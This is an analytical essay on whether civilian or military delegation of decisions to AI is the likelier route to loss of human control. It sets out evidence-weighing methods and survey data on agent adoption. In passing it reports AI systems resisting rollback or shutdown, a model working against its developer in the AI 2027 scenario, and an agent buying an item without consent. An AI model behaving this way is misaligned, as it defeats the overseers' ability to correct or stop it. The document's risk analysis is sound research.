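# Civilian or Military? What AI Deployment from 2024 to 2026 Shows about Pathways to Loss of Control

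## The civilian and military pathways to losing control of AI

In AI risk research, loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to society. It remains hypothetical. Most accounts of how it could happen start with people delegating decisions to machines because the machines are faster or cheaper, or have been right often enough. The accounts differ on who delegates. In the civilian-delegation pathway, mainly companies, markets and civil institutions hand decisions to AI step by step. The arms-race pathway mainly involves rival states, which give AI military authority to avoid falling behind.

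A government that expects to lose control of AI through the civilian pathway has reason to work on company law, labour markets and the oversight of its own agencies, while one that expects an arms race has more to gain from treaties and ways to verify them. Companies, ministries and armed forces have all used general-purpose AI since 2024, and how they have used it is evidence about which pathway is more likely.

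An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot can explain a fault in a program, while an agent can also open the files, edit them and run the tests. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

Human approval, one of several levels of authority that people can give a system, means that a person has to say yes before the system acts. Its value depends on whether that person can realistically say no. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) retells how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, declined to pass on a missile warning in September 1983. The early-warning system had reported five American missiles, and procedure required him to pass the warning up. He correctly judged it a false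 alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected on clouds. An officer with ten seconds to answer and nobody to ask would have had the same formal power but could hardly have used it.

### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control vary, though the term now appears in legislation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in use in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found that they differ even on whether people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader than either, since it covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. On a literal reading, the bill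 would cover a customer-service bot that ignores one of its instructions. The bot would not qualify if the test were whether people can still correct, stop or replace the system, because somebody can switch it off.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the harm follows from what a person wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a malfunction, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The two can overlap. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes ChaosGPT, an agent that an open-source project built on GPT-4 a month after that model's release, with instructions to destroy humanity. It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets, but accomplished little. This was misuse, and it would have been loss of control as well only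 if nobody, including its makers, had been able to shut it down.

Even a very large accident can fall short of loss of control. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. The market recovered quickly, and people could still change or withdraw the algorithms. Stix and colleagues classify such events by their severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. This scale is useful for sudden events but fits slow ones badly. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. They also use economic impact as a proxy for severity, which would show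 no harm in a society that grew rich while it lost control of its machines.

Researchers also divide loss of control by how the AI behaves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active forms. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In the active form, the AI itself circumvents or opposes oversight. Both forms can occur in either civilian or military settings. An army can drift into passive dependence on its targeting software, and an agent that runs a company's accounts could resist correction. The civilian and military pathways differ in who delegates and why, so evidence that a model deceives its testers does not by itself support one pathway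 over the other.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead divides loss of control into adversarial and accidental, and classes gradual disempowerment as accidental. An event counts as accidental if no AI system set out to undermine control, even if recovery is hard. The proposed response to accidental events resembles a circuit breaker, which makes sense for agents that drain a market of liquidity within minutes, but it is hard to see how it would help an economy that cannot run without the AI system.

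### Delegation by companies and civil institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the civilian pathway. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), sketched a related story in a 2019 blog post, *What failure looks like*. The argument below combines the two.

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes.
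2. AI systems become able to do much of that work better or more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that cede control.
3. As human work counts for less, strikes, boycotts and votes lose force. Institutions pursue profit and whatever else they can easily measure.
4. Companies that gain from automation spend some of the gains on influencing policy and public opinion, which weakens the political means of reversing course.
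5. People end up unable to command resources or change outcomes, possibly without any single event that marks the moment.

The argument relies on the claim about dependence in step 1 more than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The economy reliably supplies people with goods such as coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. The figures support this account of where ordinary people's leverage comes from, but they give no sign that it has begun to decline, and the rest of the argument is conceptual.

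Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives for step 2. The first and most obvious is competition. Second, software can be copied for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Third, employers pay payroll contributions and follow safety rules for staff but face few equivalents for AI. Fourth, when companies and workers expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill. This would make delegation hard to undo. For example, an insurer that stopped training claims assessors five years ago could not quickly put human assessors back in charge.

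The end state has two forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on capital income or public transfers, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other basics because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment would look like prosperity in the national accounts, so it would be hard to detect with the usual economic statistics.

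Christiano explains why repairs fail. Trial-and-error optimisation works well for targets that people can measure over a short time, such as reported crime or paper wealth, and less well for the things those targets stand for. For a while people notice the gap and patch it. Eventually the patching becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, so they automate it, and the automated repairs are also optimised for measurable targets. In the second part of the post, he describes AI systems that seek influence because influence-seeking scored well in training. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. By then, he said on the podcast AXRP (2021), people would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems could prevent a rollback.

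Christiano describes what happens if developers fail at alignment, that is, at making AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that even aligning each individual system would not be enough, because obedient systems would still displace the workers on whom everyone else's leverage depends.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that ceding control gives a company an advantage, which may be true in some lines of business and not in others. If an automated purchasing system's mistakes cost more than the salary of the clerk who used to catch them, competition would favor the company that kept the clerk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume that technological progress continues without interruption while human power declines. If progress stalls, the chain could stop at step 2, with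 people still in charge of fairly capable software.

Evidence of job losses needs to be assessed separately from evidence that AI is being given authority over decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts its model of the gradual pathway when AI displaces human labour, after which people can no longer afford what they need. But a company can cut staff without giving its software any authority, or let an agent approve payments without dismissing anybody. Job losses weaken people's bargaining power, while delegating decisions to AI makes it harder for them to intervene. The civilian pathway eventually requires both, though not necessarily at the same time.

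### Delegation by rival states

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the arms-race pathway. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, apply Kulveit's reasoning to armed forces. The military pathway has fewer steps than the civilian one.

1. Armed forces adopt AI to make sense of more data than their staff can read, and the pace of combat rises.
2. At that pace human decisions come too late, so commanders hand more of them to AI.
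3. Each side would prefer that both automated less, but neither trusts the other to hold back.
4. Automated systems on both sides respond to one another, and a false alarm can grow into an exchange of attacks before people understand what started it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the outcome a "flash war", after the Flash Crash. They cite documents leaked in 2014 as an early sign of willingness to automate retaliation. The documents described MonsterMind, a US system for blocking cyberattacks, and suggested that it might later strike back with no human involvement. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because it concerns a possible extension of one programme more than a decade ago.

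They also use illustrative numbers to explain why a sane leader might go along. Suppose automating weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removes the risk of defeat, a leader who minimises expected losses will automate whenever 0.99 times the cost of defeat exceeds 0.10 times the cost of extinction, which means defeat has to seem only about a tenth as bad as extinction. Few real choices are so stark. If the chance of defeat were 20%, the leader would have to think defeat half as bad as extinction, and the argument would be much weaker. The pathway therefore depends on how desperate governments believe their position is.

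A treaty could break the chain at step 3, mistrust. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each state may do best to insist that its adversary keep humans in command, since a fully automated opponent is more dangerous. But compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles used neutron emissions to distinguish a prohibited Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, but no comparable instrument can establish whether an officer or a model made a decision.

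Some of the evidence on military AI bears on how dangerous delegation would be, but not on whether any state intends to delegate. Fujimoto and Benz report simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, and most took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases.

A flash war would not always be loss of control, either. If it ended within hours and governments could still disconnect the systems, it would be an accident with irreversible consequences. Loss of control in the full sense means people cannot take the authority back afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz describe a slower route to that point, in which military operations become so opaque and complex that meaningful oversight is impractical. Their argument resembles that of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied to generals instead of managers, so gradual change alone does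 not distinguish the civilian pathway from the military one.

Accounts of each pathway also draw on the other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a corporate race in nearly the same terms as the military one, with companies replacing staff with AI because their competitors do. Christiano expects that states that slow down will fall behind both economically and militarily. An early comment on his post objected that any serious army would be robotic by the time his scenario played out, so a civilian failure would end as a military one. Civilian and military delegation could easily reinforce each other, and the pathways are claims about which contributes most to loss of control.

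### Failure inside a developer, and the case of AI 2027

Control could also be lost before any customer is involved, through a developer-internal failure, which begins in an AI company's own training, testing or internal use. If capabilities improve too fast for broad deployment to happen first, Christiano expects much the same problems to occur within an AI laboratory rather than across the world. In that case, researchers would need to watch the decisions a developer hands to its own models, such as how to write its code, run its experiments and guard its networks. The number of sales to banks or defence ministries would be a poor measure of the danger and could look reassuring right up to the failure.

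*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is the hardest scenario to classify because it includes a race between the United States and China, a failure inside a fictional developer named OpenBrain, and a civilian robot economy. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, emphasises the race, which leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

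The dates in *AI 2027* are more useful than its themes for comparing the two pathways. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them. With the Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model internally. In the ending where the race continues, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. Public release, the removal of humans from military decisions and the robot factories all come in 2028. The authorities still have formal approval then, but they almost always accept what the model recommends.

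Given that order of events, the scenario is a failure inside the developer, and the automated army and economy are ways the AI uses power it has already secured. State rivalry still contributes to the failure because it supplies the argument against stopping, but it does so before the military has handed over any weapons. A race between states can therefore lead to loss of control without following the arms-race pathway. Evidence of rivalry supports that pathway only if it also shows militaries handing authority to AI.

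The early years of the *AI 2027* scenario look much like what *Gradual Disempowerment* would lead one to expect. In the scenario, companies fit unreliable agents into their work in 2025, and in late 2026 the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain while bureaucracy slows the integration. Seeing more agents in offices than in armies in 2026 would therefore not be enough to tell the two accounts apart. The *AI 2027* team also treats its dates as approximate. At publication, 2027 was its single most likely year, but its median estimates were somewhat later, and a July 2025 update pushed the forecast for superhuman coding back by a year and a half.

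### What each pathway predicts for 2024 to 2026

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues date the steps they describe, so any prediction for 2024 to 2026 is an inference from the mechanism. The kind of decision that people delegate follows fairly directly from each account, because companies compete on cost and armed forces on speed. The order in which companies and armed forces delegate is less certain, since armed forces may want AI sooner than they can buy it. A prediction that both pathways share is about as probable whichever pathway is dominant (its likelihood ratio is near one), so it cannot help to choose between them.

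| Question | Civilian-delegation pathway | Arms-race pathway | Do the two share the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delegates first? | Companies, then public agencies that buy similar products | Armed forces and intelligence agencies, earliest where a rival is close or a war is under way | No, but slow military purchasing could put companies first on either pathway |
| Which decisions? | Frequent ones with a measurable result, such as purchasing, hiring, logistics and investment | Ones where delay is dangerous, such as targeting, cyber defence and retaliation | No |
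| At what authority? | Drafts and recommendations at first; approval becomes routine, then lapses where checking costs more than mistakes | Recommendations to commanders at first; approval lapses where waiting could lose a battle | Yes: authority starts low and rises. The reason for the rise differs |
| Under whose pressure? | Competing companies, investors and customers | Rival states, whose progress officials give as the reason to automate | In part: both predict competitive pressure, from different competitors |
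| Can people take the authority back? | Yes in these years, while staff and skills remain; at greater cost as they disappear | Yes in peacetime, though a state that does so alone fears falling behind; nobody can take back a strike | Yes: authority is mostly recoverable in these years and less so later |

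## How to choose evidence that separates the two pathways

The evidence has to help show whether the civilian or the military pathway would lead to loss of control first, if it occurs. This is separate from how likely loss of control is. For example, if AI systems everywhere turned out to fail more often than people thought, loss of control would become more likely, but that would not show whether companies or armies were the more probable source.

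Where control is first lost matters because the loss can then spread. *AI 2027* counts as a developer-internal failure because control is first lost inside the developer, even though the scenario includes an automated army.

The pathway to loss of control could be civilian, military, developer-internal, or a combination of these. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could help to detect loss of control, gives reasons to include the last two. One of its threat models starts inside an AI laboratory, where an agent recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. The study also mentions hybrid cases, such as agents that work across several platforms without any single organisation overseeing all of their activity.

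Both pathways nearly always play some part, so the answer should be "a combination" only where neither would have been enough alone. Suppose a supplier wants to withdraw a faulty model that runs both a banking system and an army's logistics. If the army's dependence alone makes withdrawal impossible, the answer is military. If the supplier could have withdrawn the model despite either customer's objections but not despite both, the answer is a combination.

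### The likelihood ratio

Intelligence analysts have long faced the same problem, because most evidence fits several explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Evidence helps distinguish between explanations only if it is more probable under one than under another.

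The likelihood ratio measures that difference. It is the probability of an observation if one pathway is dominant, divided by its probability if the other is. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, shows what to do with it. For an observation E:

P(civilian | E) / P(military | E) = [P(civilian) / P(military)] × [P(E | civilian) / P(E | military)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* uses the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, seeing it doubles the odds that war is imminent, whatever they were before.

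The figures in the two examples below are illustrative. Both examples start from even odds between the civilian and military pathways, or 50% each if those are the only two answers.

Suppose the number of people who use AI at work rises. The probability of this is 0.8 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.7 if the military one is, since people would find good models useful either way. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability of the civilian pathway from 50% to 53%. It would take more than eight independent observations of this strength to match one with a ratio of 3.

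Suppose companies stop requiring approval for large purchases by AI agents while armed forces keep it for comparable decisions. If this has a probability of 0.6 under the civilian pathway and 0.2 under the military one, seeing it would triple the odds of the civilian pathway, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. Not seeing it has a probability of 0.4 under the civilian pathway and 0.8 under the military one, so that would halve the odds, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%.

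These probabilities are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If 0.5 and 0.3 were better figures for the purchasing example, the ratio would be 1.67 instead of 3, and the probability of the civilian pathway would reach only 63%. Anyone who reports a ratio should also report how much it changes when these probabilities change slightly.

Allowing four answers weakens the conclusion further. If each starts at 25%, and the purchasing observation has a probability of 0.5 under both the developer-internal and the combined answers, the civilian answer rises to 33%, the military one falls to 11%, and the other two rise to 28% each. The 0.5 reflects the fact that a developer could lose control of a model whatever its customers do. The observation still favours civilian over military by three to one, but the civilian answer is only slightly ahead of the other two because they also gain some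 of the probability that the military answer loses.

Heuer's method puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and tells analysts to look for evidence against each hypothesis. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, reports that the only proper academic test of the method, by Dhami, Belton and Mandel in 2019, found it ineffective. He also objects to discarding a hypothesis because one or a few items contradict it. With likelihood ratios, a contrary item instead lowers the odds of the hypothesis in proportion to the item's strength. The ratios do not improve the judgements behind them, and the main benefit of writing the numbers down is probably that other people can see which one they dispute.

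### Five levels of authority

An observation about AI use has little value unless we know what people allow the AI to do. The scale below has five levels of delegation. Its invented examples illustrate that a company and an army can delegate to the same degree.

| Level | What the AI may do | Civilian example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts | Prepares material that a person edits and uses | Writes a reply to a customer's complaint | Writes a first version of an intelligence summary |
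| 2. Recommends | Proposes a decision that a person takes and carries out | Ranks loan applications for a credit officer | Ranks possible targets for a targeting officer |
| 3. Acts after approval | Carries out an action once a person agrees to it | Pays a supplier after a manager approves the invoice | Fires at an incoming drone after an operator authorises the shot |
| 4. Acts unless stopped | Carries out an action unless a person objects in time | Reorders stock at midnight unless a buyer cancels | Launches an interceptor after a countdown unless an officer vetoes it |
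| 5. Acts without case-by-case review | Carries out actions within set limits, and people review totals or samples | Blocks suspicious card payments | Selects and attacks radar sites inside a set area |

The difference between level 3 and level 4 is easy to overlook in a product description, but it determines whether an action goes ahead when nobody is paying attention. An inattentive manager delays a payment at level 3, whereas an inattentive buyer at level 4 has in effect agreed to the order. If the veto period is too short for anyone to use, level 4 becomes level 5 in practice.

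Scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. A recent scale for agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), ranks them by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It places OpenAI's browser agent Operator at the collaborator level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level.

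A scale based on the user's role works well for describing products but less well for comparing institutions, because one product can act at several levels. For example, an agent at the approver level may edit files without review but ask before it deletes them. Descriptions of the same level also vary. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an approver may have to agree to consequential actions. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the agent needs the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, so it could make a large payment unseen if it met no obstacle. It is safer to assign a level to each kind of action than to each product.

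Researchers should also record the level people intended separately from what happened. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Operator to find the cheapest option and it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. The purchase looks like level 5, but nobody had delegated it, so researchers should count it as a failure rather than as evidence that people are choosing to hand over authority.

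Approval can also be nominal. A manager who approves 400 invoices in ten minutes has the authority that level 3 requires but does not exercise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to avoid meaningless approvals as an open design question for agents that consult people only occasionally. A record of how long people took to decide and how often they refused is therefore better evidence of human control than a rule that requires approval.

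### Authority, failure and recoverability

The danger from an AI system depends on how much authority people have delegated to it, how likely it is to fail, and how far people can recover from a failure. These three factors can vary independently. Stix and colleagues compare a military system that transcribes archive documents with one that selects targets. They argue that a malfunction in the targeting system would do more harm and leave less time to respond, though it is not necessarily more likely.

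The volume of use can be a very misleading guide to the number of irreversible errors, as another hypothetical example shows. Suppose companies let agents place a million purchase orders a year. One in a thousand is wrong, and people can cancel or resell all but 1% of those, which leaves ten errors that nobody can undo. Suppose also that an army lets a system make a thousand attacks, and one in fifty hits the wrong object. None of these attacks can be reversed, so the army has 20 irreversible errors, twice as many as the companies, from a thousandth as many actions.

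Attacks and purchases can both be irreversible, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo their effects. But loss of control depends on whether people can take back the authority they gave an AI system. A company can correct every wrong entry its accounting agent makes and still be unable to dismiss the agent, because nobody on the staff knows how to close the books. A record of spectacular accidents may therefore be weak evidence about loss of control.

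Adoption data reflect only the first of the three quantities, delegated authority, and often only indirectly. A survey that counts users would rank a drafting assistant used by ten thousand employees (level 1) far above a single agent that pays suppliers unsupervised (level 5). Even a perfect survey of authority would not measure the failure rate or the prospects of recovery, so it could show which institutions delegate most but not which will lose control first.

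Research on failure has nearly the opposite limitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. No study gave strong grounds to expect its results to hold in real deployment. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the review excludes loss of control through delegation. Its ratings therefore cannot be used as the missing failure rate for a bank's payment agents or an army's drones.

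Recoverability is the hardest to observe, since the decisive test would be a failed attempt to take back control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that by the time loss of control is evident, it may be too late to prevent it. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether an organisation still employs people who can do the work and whether it has ever run for a week with the AI turned off. These signs are useful for both pathways, but adoption surveys rarely include them.

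### Common causes and unequal starting points

Better models encourage companies and armed forces to use more AI at the same time. Suppose a new model is the first that can plan deliveries reliably, and within a year both retailers and army logistics units use it. Both increases are real, but because the better model caused both, they are weak evidence for either the civilian pathway or an arms race.

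One remedy is to compare what different institutions let the same model do. If retailers let it place orders at level 4 while the army keeps it at level 2, the quality of the model cannot explain the difference. But the army may, for example, have to wait for security certification, in which case the gap reflects slow purchasing and could close in a year. The comparison would be stronger if it covered units that already had certification and still chose to require approval.

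Growth rates are hard to compare when the starting points differ. If companies go from 200,000 to 300,000 agents and armed forces go from 100 to 400, military use has grown by 300% and company use by 50%, but companies have added 100,000 agents and armed forces 300. Either calculation could support a claim about who is moving faster, but neither accounts for how many decisions each institution could have delegated.

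Shares are better than counts but have a subtler version of the same problem. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On a standard (logistic) curve, an institution that goes from 2% to 6% in a year is moving at the same underlying pace as one that goes from 50% to 76%, even though the first share has tripled and the second has grown by about half. An army that follows companies along the same curve a few years later would therefore appear to be adopting the technology faster than the companies. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing institutions when they had reached the same share, and by reporting the share of eligible decisions at each authority level alongside the growth rate.

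### Counting the same evidence twice

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to Bayesian reasoning in forensics, notes that ten independent items with a ratio of 10 each are worth as much as one item with a ratio of ten billion. Multiplying the ratios of items that are not independent gives absurd confidence.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence than two copies, but weaker than two separate investigations. Indicators of AI adoption often share a source in the same way. For example, the number of companies with agents, the number of agent licences and the seller's revenue from agents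 may all reflect the same sales campaign.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a simple correction for a common form of dependence. It counts k dependent sources as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The correction holds for normally distributed errors of equal variance, so it is only a rough guide for adoption data. The table applies it to three indicators that each have a ratio of 3, starting from even odds.

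| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent indicators | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the favoured pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | about 5.2 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | about 3.6 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the second and third indicators together raise the figure from 75%, based on the first indicator alone, to 78%. Treating all three as independent would raise it to 96%.

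Correcting for repeated reports from one source can also go too far. Shao and colleagues gave language models simulated puzzles in which two sources each supplied three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. They then told the models to count each source only once, which was right when the reports from one source were copies. When the reports erred independently, this rule discarded evidence, and two models that followed it in all 744 such puzzles moved further from the correct probability than they had been without it. Similarly, if one company runs three surveys, the second and third still add some evidence, particularly if they used different samples.

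Dependent items can even be stronger evidence together than separately. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives the example of two independent witnesses in a criminal case who tell the same unusual story. One might have invented it, but both are unlikely to have invented the same story. The article recommends judging such items jointly, by how probable the whole group is under each hypothesis.

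Corroborating a single fact in this way can strengthen the evidence only up to a limit. Each additional survey makes it more certain that user numbers rose, but if the rise itself has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, no number of surveys that merely confirm it can raise the combined ratio above 1.14.

### Military secrecy and missing data

Because companies advertise their agents while armed forces classify many of their systems, a count of public examples will tend to favour the civilian pathway even if both sectors delegate equally to AI. When expected evidence is missing, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to ask whether the activity has not happened, is normally invisible, is being concealed, or whether nobody has looked for it.

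Silence is stronger evidence that a system does not exist when the public would probably have found out about it. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that some army has a level 5 cyber-defence system, and a 20% chance that outsiders would learn of the system if it existed. The probability of silence is then 80% if the system exists and 100% if it does not (leaving aside false reports), so silence lowers the probability that the system exists only from 50% to 44%. If the same question concerned an airline's booking system, and there were a 90% chance that customers or regulators would expose it, silence would lower the probability from 50% to 9%.

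A lack of public information is not evidence that a secret system exists, either. Armed forces classify both dull and alarming equipment, and if every gap counts as proof of concealment, nothing could disprove the claim. It makes sense to record a poorly observed category as "unknown", with a wide range of probabilities. The same applies to frontier developers, whose internal use of their own models is also largely hidden.

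Public claims about autonomy also call for skepticism, because an army may exaggerate its systems' autonomy to deter an enemy, and a software company may do the same to please investors. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests noting beside each piece of evidence how easily someone could conceal or fake it, and who would have an incentive to.

### Choosing indicators before looking at the data

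The Forecasting Research Institute tried to choose indicators of AI risk systematically in its project *Conditional Trees*. It interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting), and turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, though the exact multiple is unreliable with only eight respondents.

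Its measure of informativeness also accounts for how likely an event is, so an event that would greatly change everyone's opinion but will almost certainly not happen makes a poor indicator. One high-scoring question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Thresholds like these leave little room for argument about whether the event happened. But the question was designed to be informative about extinction, and it would help separate the pathways only if it also covered whether a civil agency or an army had given the AI that power.

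The people who set the probabilities should include some who disagree. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants worked together to find questions that would most change their minds by 2030. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Advocates of the civilian and military pathways could work together on likelihood ratios in the same way. Where they cannot agree on a ratio, it would be honest to run the calculation with each side's figure.

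A researcher who wants to use an indicator should complete this checklist before seeing the result:

1. Define the observation with a population, a date and a threshold, so that people who disagree about the pathways could agree on whether it happened.
2. State the kind of action and its authority level. If the indicator counts only users, licences or money, treat it as weak evidence of delegation.
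3. Write down how probable the observation is under each of the four answers, and give a reason from the mechanism of each pathway.
4. Calculate the likelihood ratio for the civilian and military answers, then repeat it with less favourable guesses. Set the indicator aside if the ratio ends up close to 1.
5. Calculate what the opposite result would mean. Reject any indicator that supports the same pathway however it turns out.
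6. Check whether better or cheaper models would produce the observation under both pathways. Where possible, compare institutions that have access to the same model.
7. Record the starting share and the number of decisions that the institution could have delegated.
8. List other indicators that rely on the same survey, company or event, and give the whole group one likelihood ratio.
9. Estimate the chance that outsiders would see the thing if it existed. If the chance is small, enter silence as "unknown".
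10. Date the interpretation and keep it. If the data suggest a different reading, publish the original beside the new one and explain the change.

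## How to measure the use of AI agents in companies

Company surveys are the most plentiful evidence on civilian use of AI, and since 2025 many of them have asked about agents. Their results differ enough to support very different claims. In the UK and Ireland, 78% of senior executives told the software company Salesforce that their organisations already used AI agents, according to TechRound's *What Is Agentic AI*. Use was far lower in DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses commissioned by the UK's technology ministry and conducted between February and May 2025. About 16% of the businesses used any AI. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 7% of those AI users used agentic AI, which implies about 1% of all the businesses surveyed.

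Both figures could be correct. Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 110 executives, while the government's sample included very small firms, and most businesses are small.

### From "uses AI" to "runs agents in production"

A survey's headline figure for AI use depends heavily on which stage of adoption it counts. A company uses AI if one employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email. It runs an agent in production when the agent takes steps in a live process, meaning work whose results reach customers, suppliers or the accounts. Most companies go through experiments and pilots in between.

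Many headlines report how many companies are "scaling" agents, which is an imperfect measure of how many use them in production. A wholesaler with a single agent that reorders stock every night uses one in a live process but may not think of itself as scaling agents. A bank that gives 20,000 employees an agent for searching internal documents is scaling, even though the agent only searches and changes nothing in other systems.

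The meaning of "agent" varies too. The consultancy McKinsey defines agents for its survey respondents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. A strict reading of this definition excludes most chatbots. Dataiku, which sells AI software, asked 685 chief information officers in eight countries how many agents their companies had. In the United Arab Emirates, 15% reported more than 500, according to The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). A company could reach 500 by letting every team configure its own assistant, so the count may reflect how easy agents are to create more than what they do.

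### McKinsey: 40% of large organisations

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was flat at 22%.

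If the 595 respondents from large organisations were a random sample, the margin of error on the 40% would be about four percentage points either way. The rise from 27% is too large to be sampling error. But people chose whether to answer the online survey, and those with an AI programme may have been more willing to. The survey also counts individuals rather than companies, so a company with two respondents would count twice.

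Scaling agents in "at least one function" is a low bar. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* shows that 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, with manufacturing last at 3%. The shares for the eleven functions add up to 84%, and roughly 29% of respondents report scaling agents anywhere, so the average organisation that does so has scaled them in about three functions. Much of the work in IT and knowledge management, where agents are most common, is internal.

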